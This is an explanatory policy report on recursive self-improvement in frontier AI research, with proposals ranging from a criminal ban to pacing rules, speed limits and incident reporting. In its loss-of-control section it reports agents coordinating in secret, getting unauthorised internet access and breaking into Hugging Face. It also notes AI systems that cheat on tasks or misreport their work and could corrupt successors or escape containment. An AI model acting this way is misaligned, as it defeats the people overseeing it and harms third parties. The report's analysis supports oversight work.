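# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: should governments act on unlikely but extreme scenarios?

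## How AI companies automate their own research, and the outcomes people fear

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. It was a thought experiment for decades, but is now a stated aim of several frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies already give much of their own research to AI agents, which are programs that take a goal, write and run code, read the results and continue with little help. People still choose what to work on and decide when a model is ready for use. It is uncertain how long that will last and what governments should do in the meantime.

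### From Good's machine to today's loop

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote Good's conclusion usually leave out this condition.

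Good had sketched the process more concretely three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then paying many times more for one with that of a baby, and a little more again for a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. By 1965 he thought the ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations). Both dates passed without such a machine. This does not refute his argument, which doesn't depend on a date, but it is a reason to be cautious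 about anyone's timetable.

AI companies today divide the work of improving a model among people, AI agents and automated graders, whereas Good pictured one machine designing the next. People pick a problem and set a target. Agents, often many at once, propose changes, write the code and run experiments on large computer clusters. Automated graders, which can be software tests, proof checkers or other AI models, score the results. Changes that score well go into the next model or into the tools that people and agents use to build it. This process doesn't require a program to rewrite itself, because the current model helps build a separate, later one.

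*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them partly by who checks each improvement. In some systems a person reviews every change. In others, automated graders score the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and people still audit it. Open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also change the standard, remains rare. The survey covers published work, so it misses most of the work inside the frontier companies. Its most useful finding is that gains are strongest where a machine can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and weaker elsewhere.

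*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test in which agents running on the company's Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models.

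### What the work consists of, and who does it

AI research automation is any use of AI that speeds up the scientific and engineering work of making AI more capable. It ranges from a chatbot fixing a bug to a laboratory with no human researchers. Companies have automated some parts of this work more than others.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute, the computing power needed to train models, run them and test ideas. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, look for bugs, collect data and make everything run more efficiently. An earlier interview study, which the report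 cites, split the work into six tasks. Scientists do most of the work of creating hypotheses and designing experiments, engineers do most of the work of running experiments and analysing the results, and both communicate and study other people's work.

AI agents have taken over the engineering part of AI research first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' disclosures. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was getting 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

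These counts measure activity and are little help in judging who has authority. To judge that, Pistillo and colleagues separate doing the work from reviewing it and making decisions about it. Companies have nearly handed over the work itself to AI systems. Other AI systems now do much of the review too, because people cannot read code as fast as agents write it; Anthropic describes its own human code review as a new bottleneck. Companies have delegated decisions the least. Senior people still set the overall direction and approve expensive or hard-to-reverse steps, such as a large training run or a release.

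By August 2026, AI "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from 1% or less at the end of the winter. "Led" means that agents completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved the output, not that agents decided what the company should study.

The skill that people still hold is research taste, which means knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tried to measure it using 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time,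 and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving but still well behind people, and these results depend on a Claude model's judgment.

Current systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their own work, as Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

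Favaro and Clark argue that big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that, so even if taste never improves, each researcher can steer far more work than before.

### Three futures, and which of them is a tail

The same essay sets out three ways things could go from here.

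In one scenario, the trend stalls. Curves that look exponential may turn out to be S-shaped. More data and compute may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress would require a new idea. Chips and electricity could also run short. Even then, Anthropic expects large changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use the models that already exist. It does not think a stall is likely, because none of the trends it measures has started to level off.

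In another scenario, gains compound while people continue to set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this scenario. The pace would still depend on the steps that had not sped up, which is why the backlog of work awaiting human review matters so much.

The remaining possibility is that AI systems become able to design and train their successors without people. Progress would then go as fast as compute and more efficient methods allow, and people would move to oversight and checking. Anthropic calls this plausible but not inevitable, and says it is least certain about how alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) would turn out. Highly capable models might solve the problem, or small faults in today's models might grow from one generation to the next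 until people lose control. Anthropic sells this technology, which is a reason to treat its picture of unbroken progress with some care, although a company interested only in sales would be unlikely to publicize the risk of losing control.

A tail scenario is an extremely harmful outcome that people judge unlikely or whose likelihood they do not know. The usual example is AI that builds its successors, especially if this leads to an intelligence explosion, in which the process speeds itself up and compresses years of progress into months or less. Only some people regard this as a tail scenario. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of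 AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and all but two said it could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). Saying that it could happen does not imply a particular probability, and 25 people is a small sample.

Some people, at the far end of the range of views, treat this scenario as close to their main forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from this that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation.

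Extreme outcomes are also possible in a future where people stay in charge. If 100 people can do the work of 100,000, a great deal depends on who those 100 are. Favaro and Clark mention surveillance of whole populations and influence campaigns that tailor their manipulation to each individual. Neither requires a machine that designs its successor, so even a government that dismisses full automation as science fiction has extreme risks to consider.

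### How automation could raise the risk

Toner and colleagues trace the added danger to two effects of automation. The first is that people understand less of the work. Researchers already find it hard to follow everything today's systems produce. As agents do more, the process yields fewer results in a form people can read and leaves less time to read them. A company then becomes less able to spot a fault in a model before that model helps to build the next. Its managers may reluctantly accept this, because a rival that checks less moves faster.

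Faster progress also leaves everyone less time to react. A regulator who needs two years to write a rule can keep up with a technology that changes every five years, but if it changes every six months, the regulator will finish the rule after several generations of models have been replaced. The public may not see the change, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues suggest that in the worst case, progress speeds up in secret and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to act in the world.

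The literature usually goes on to describe three kinds of harm, which Chan and colleagues outline fairly. One is that dangerous capabilities could develop faster than defences. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at machine speed and keep pace with each other. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

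Another feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot stop them. A misaligned system that does research could corrupt the training of its successors or escape the computers meant to contain it. Something like this escape happened in July 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents were not building a new model, so the episode is evidence about containment but provides little evidence about corrupted successors. Pistillo and colleagues stress that the danger does not depend on a full loop, because a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions could do damage now.

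In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no real say over the future and no way to regain it. They insist that evidence of serious disruption is not yet evidence for any of these outcomes. Each step from a local failure to a permanent one needs its own argument.

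Of the feared harms, concentration of power gets the least attention in popular accounts. Courts, legislatures, rival firms and rival states can check one another only while none of them is vastly better than the rest at planning and acting. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might strike first. A small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. A government that has automated its own functions needs fewer people to cooperate, which removes an old obstacle to seizing power.

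Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may not happen. AI could become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general. Laboratory experiments and supply chains take time, however capable the software is. AI might also speed up safety research, and wide access to the technology could preserve some balance of power.

### Deciding without probabilities

Insurers can use past claims to estimate how many drivers will crash next year. Recursive self-improvement has no comparable record. It is a case of deep uncertainty, which means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model for estimating them.

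Toner and colleagues describe how people can interpret the same evidence about AI progress in opposite ways. At the time of their workshop, in July 2025, the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A person who expected slow progress could see this as a bottleneck and a sign of limited general intelligence. A person who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software tools and predict that the models would catch up as soon as somebody fixed them. People also disagree about what successes mean. When agents take over more tasks, one side sees progress accelerating, while the other thinks the easy tasks are going first and progress is nearing a limit. Whether the loop of AI improving AI would sustain itself or fade is partly a question of mathematics and measurement, but Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will bring the two sides together. They warn that an intelligence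 explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. The workshop participants nonetheless broadly agreed that one was possible and that this called for preparation.

The policy question is whether governments should act now on scenarios that could cause extreme and perhaps permanent harm, when nobody can credibly say how likely they are or when they might happen. Some people want governments to ban or limit recursive self-improvement now, because it may be too late once it has started. Others want governments to build the means to monitor and slow AI development now, but to impose restrictions only once agreed warning signs appear. Still others say governments should not make policy for these scenarios at all, because restricting a useful technology would do real harm to prevent a catastrophe that is only a guess.

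## The case for banning or limiting self-improvement now

Supporters of immediate limits include a think tank, two members of Congress and four nonprofits that have gone to court in California. They want different limits but share an argument. They say that the worst outcome would be irreversible, that a clear warning may come too late to act on, and that competing companies will not hold back for long on their own. They conclude that governments must set limits before AI systems can build their successors without people.

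### From irreversible harm to a ban

Supporters mostly quote the companies on how bad things could get. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a filing in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The four nonprofits that brought the complaint agree with these warnings, writing that the defendants "are not wrong".

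This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Amodei's 25% estimate covers AI as a whole, and self-improvement is only one way it could go badly. The incidents that open the complaint, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, were serious, but people could recover from them. As Sienicki and Sienicki insist, it takes a separate argument to show that such incidents could lead to a permanent catastrophe.

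Still, irreversibility matters even if nobody knows the odds. A country that delays a useful technology unnecessarily loses something but can start again, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. That asymmetry supports a pause that governments can lift later more than it supports a permanent ban. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, disagrees with the bill now before Congress on roughly this point. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone.

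Experts were worried about late warnings before this year's incidents. In September 2025, about 200 of them, some of whom had worked for companies such as Anthropic, Baidu and Google DeepMind, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. "Governments must act decisively before the window for meaningful intervention closes," they wrote, as quoted in eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, explained why the window might be short in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

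Events since then give this some support. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company took nearly two weeks to find out, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The speed-up at Anthropic was also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, and that the acceleration becomes plain only when unreleased models are included. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

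But METR noticed while people at Anthropic were still choosing the research directions and Congress still had time to pass a law, so the claim that clear warnings will come too late is too strong. It is easier to defend the claim that outsiders learn late and learn only part of the story. Some of the findings that most shaped METR's view of the risk were too sensitive to include in its public report. A legislature that starts drafting a law at that point is already late. The same facts also support writing the thresholds into law today and imposing restrictions only when a company crosses one.

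On competition, supporters can point to promises by AI companies. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In early September, Sanders's office wrote that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. Brakel (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, where he directs policy, argued more generally in *We must pressure AI companies* that private AI companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves".

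The record since then is more mixed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, after Florida had asked a judge to bar it from developing new ones without outside oversight. A spokesperson told Reuters that training would not resume until the company had added safeguards. Several chief executives have also said they would like the whole industry to slow down, but agreeing to do so together could expose their companies to lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses three of the same companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and SpaceX's AI arm of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

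This is probably the best argument for a law rather than more promises. A government can impose one limit on every company at once, so no company has to trust its rivals or worry about competition law. Unfortunately, countries also have to trust their rivals. An American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and whether it would help or hurt depends on how rivals respond and whether anyone can check what they are doing. Brakel accepts this. He wants governments to invest in hardware verification, which uses the chips themselves to check how a rival is using its compute, so that a deal including both China and the United States becomes possible.

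The argument concludes that governments must act before the loop closes. That requires deciding where it closes, and opinions differ widely. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune, that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. On that view, a mild form of self-improvement already exists. The line could fall anywhere between a coding assistant and a laboratory with no human researchers, and current proposals put it in quite different places.

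### What they are asking for

Brakel makes the most direct demand, that governments press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He credits the idea to Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief. The statement, dated 28 September 2026, is advocacy with no legal force. It doesn't specify how much use should be allowed, or who would decide that the safety research is finished.

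Brakel was responding to a statement by world leaders, which he praised as the first in which heads of state recognised that companies cannot manage AI's risks alone. The leaders asked for much milder measures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They call on companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask United Nations members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

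The leaders did not mention self-improvement, let alone ask for a ban, pause or limit on it. Their call is not binding, and nobody signed it for the United States or China. Its most concrete request also has a gap. If "deployment" means release to the public, a company could use one model to build the next, and that one to build another, before any outside tester saw the result. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

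Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal crime, impose a pause and set up a new cabinet department. The definition of what it bans seems to have changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a higher bar in the bill they introduced on 23 September, which requires that a system beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

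The pause is separate from the ban. It would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, start immediately, and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Unlike Brakel's limit, which would last until the science was ready, the pause could end with alignment unsolved. It could also last for years if Congress failed to fund the department.

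The bill covers self-improvement through what its sponsors call "precursor" traits. It lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026). The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including deploying it inside the company that made it. This closes the gap in the leaders' call. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

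The bill has not become law. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but a bill would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves.

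Casar now also wants a smaller bill. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would stop self-improvement from going ahead "unabated" until people had better control of the situation, and he thought some Republicans might back it. Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill. The narrow ban is a priority but does not yet have its own text.

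On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance and violates California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are kinds of research: recursive self-improvement, and work towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe, systems that break into other people's computers, and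 systems that could escape their developers' control.

As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. The plaintiffs' claim about breaking into other people's computers is stronger than their claim about self-improvement, because break-ins are already illegal and the plaintiffs can point to things that have happened. On self-improvement, they have to persuade a judge to forbid a research method that no legislature has banned, on the grounds that it might do harm later. Including self-improvement in the list may matter more politically than in court.

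### What exactly would the law forbid?

The main objection, which Reason makes well, is that nobody has written a legal definition that separates dangerous self-improvement from the ordinary use of coding tools. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. It relies instead on its first precursor trait, which is very broad. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies are developing and using now.

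The wording causes trouble beyond the frontier companies because it bans systems based on what they are capable of doing, regardless of how anyone uses them. A hospital that uses a capable model to sort its records could possess a banned system even if nobody there has ever trained an AI model. The criminal penalties also cover recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to break the law.

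Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to cover today's models. When Casar announced it, he said Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and he plainly thinks some already exist. This position is consistent, but it turns a ban on self-improvement into a ban on most of the best models. It also fits poorly with the bill's plan to let companies apply for charters once the pause ends. Any model that is very good at programming can speed up AI research, so it is hard to see which advanced model would qualify.

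Aguirre's account of the danger suggests a better place to draw the legal line. Fortune notes that some companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into the making of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the job fully autonomously. Aguirre sees the danger in the fully autonomous kind. A law limited to that kind would exempt coding assistants and nearly everything else the companies do today, since people still supervise the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads.

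If warnings are as unreliable as supporters fear, a rule that takes effect only at full autonomy may come too late. It would also be easy to evade. A company could keep one employee to approve each new model and truthfully tell the regulator that a person was in charge. Pistillo and colleagues found that other AI systems already do much of the reviewing, so the law would have to define how much a person must understand before an approval counts.

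Other ways of drawing the line also have faults. A limit on the speed of progress would need a measurement that a court could rely on, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before has a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, from a modest speed-up to an alarming one. The 10^25 threshold for the pause is far clearer, because a company can count the operations in a training run, but it measures only the size of the run, and a model below the threshold might be just as useful for building the next one. Brakel's wording, which would limit the *use* of self-improvement, at least targets conduct, but inspectors would need to see inside the companies to enforce it, and the same agent might work on both payroll software and training code.

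Vague wording is a bigger problem in a criminal law than in a regulation. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence for having a system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence could be challenged on that ground. Regulators routinely work with vaguer terms. Congress could tell an agency to limit automated AI research, let it set and revise the exact limit, and have it enforce the rules through licences and fines before resorting to prison. That would address much of Reason's criticism, but the hardest decision, where to set the limit, would fall to an agency that does not yet exist.

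## The case for preparing now and restricting later

Nobody yet knows where a legal limit on self-improvement should go. Many people who take an intelligence explosion seriously therefore think governments should develop the ability to monitor and slow automated research, then choose restrictions once they know more. Toner and colleagues reached this conclusion in January 2026, when they wrote that extreme scenarios warrant "preparatory action now".

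An economist would call this buying an option. The government pays a modest, certain cost today to keep open a choice that it might otherwise lose. This makes sense if the government will learn something useful before it has to decide, will still have time to act, and can prepare cheaply. People who want limits now mostly doubt that there will be time, while those who want no policy for these scenarios tend to doubt that preparation will stay cheap or stop short of restrictions.

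### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier ...". Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development, or of its automation, without a general halt. Nolan (2026) reported the next day that senior executives had signed. The number of signatories soon reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), and included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei and Clark of Anthropic.

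The signatories argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and pointed out that it was limited, since the employees wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

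That restraint helps explain why so many people signed. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion next year and someone who thinks it improbable can both want a reliable way to slow AI development. But it also makes the letter a poor guide to policy, because "pacing" could mean anything from a reporting rule to a shutdown of the largest computer clusters.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but with no worse aims, could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions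 of dollars in damage.

He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought they had no good answer for how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later models. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for waiting than irreversibility alone because it includes a use for the time. It also provides a way to judge a slowdown, which would be wasted if the alignment work did not advance.

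His September plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law now makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

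In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This requirement would cover models long before their public release. Amodei still opposes a stop or a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

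The most original element is the speed limit, which would make a company wait after training a frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four successive generations a year, however fast the agents work. With a 60-day wait, the maximum would be about six. The rule would have little effect while a generation takes many months to build, and the most effect in the scenario people fear, when the building time shrinks to weeks or days.

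Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 links a year. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. The gap between 14 days and his own recommendation shows how little one company is willing to give up while its rivals keep going. A wait also limits the number of steps but not their size, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Somebody would also have to decide which models are new enough to require a wait.

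CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei described two ways to control the broader pace of frontier AI development. A government could limit the computing power companies devote to AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until suitable safeguards exist. He is open to both but prefers the second, because a company can shorten its own pause by making its technology safer. He suggested that Congress could empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted.

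*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with all three points, but he objects to the strategy behind them, in which Anthropic stays at the front of the race so that it can pull other companies towards better practices. He thinks that those practices are still woefully inadequate and that staying in front speeds up the race.

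### Pacing as an if-then rule

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that mostly works on speeding up innovation, has made the most detailed case for preparing now. Its August 2026 report divides the employees' letter into three claims: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The employees gave no specific justification for any of these claims, so IFP looked for justifications itself.

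IFP found the most support for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, had been doubling about every seven months. There were also less clear signs that models' research taste was improving. But automating research might not speed up progress. In August, Anthropic's own tests showed capability rising faster than before, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. IFP acknowledged that even full automation might only sustain the existing trend, for example if data ran short or if gains in mathematics and code did not carry over to messier work. Three months later, METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which strengthens the case that automation speeds up progress.

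IFP was more tentative about the second claim. It found the familiar dangers (attack outpacing defence, loss of control, concentrated power) plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate with the evidence available. It also raised a political risk that people on both sides tend to overlook, and that could worry even someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is fantasy. If a serious incident occurs and the government has no plan, frightened voters will demand action and may get a crude response. IFP's example is a ban on new AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

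IFP answered that the third claim depends on what pacing means, and it proposed a definition. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and talent from that research to other work. Some of these resources would go to running existing models for customers and developing new applications. The rest would go to research that makes further automation safer by improving the models or by making society more resilient, for instance with better defences against engineered viruses.

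An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that sets out in advance what must happen once a stated threshold is crossed. It appeals politically because people who disagree about the future can agree on it today. A sceptic who is sure that nobody will reach the threshold expects to give up nothing by accepting it, and someone who is alarmed gets an assurance that restrictions will follow if the threshold is crossed. IFP hopes for such bargains, which seems reasonable as long as the threshold is clear and both sides expect the commitment to be honoured.

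IFP and Amodei use the same word for rather different things. Amodei thinks progress is already too fast. IFP writes that a paced version of automated research might still be much faster than today's progress, and that it is not arguing that automation currently justifies slowing down. It worries that jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos could happen every week or every day.

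Requiring companies to move resources is also harder to police than requiring them to stop work. The same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments. Research on making models follow instructions can also make them more capable, so a company could relabel much of its ordinary work as safety research. A regulator would need to see what the chips were doing and understand it well enough to object.

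### Which measures are cheap enough to take now

IFP sets five tests for any policy adopted before the risks are clear. The policy should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. It should do little harm, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. And it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The Sanders and Casar bill fails at least the second test, since it would outlaw models that hospitals and other ordinary users already have.

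The third test describes what policy analysts call a low-regret measure. IFP lists 23 measures that it believes pass all five tests, and several are convincing.

Incident reporting is the clearest example. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, even if the model involved is used only internally. The company would also have to explain how it weighs risks before internal deployment and send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries. A rule like this would be worth having even if AI research didn't speed up any further, because agents that break into other people's computers are already a problem.

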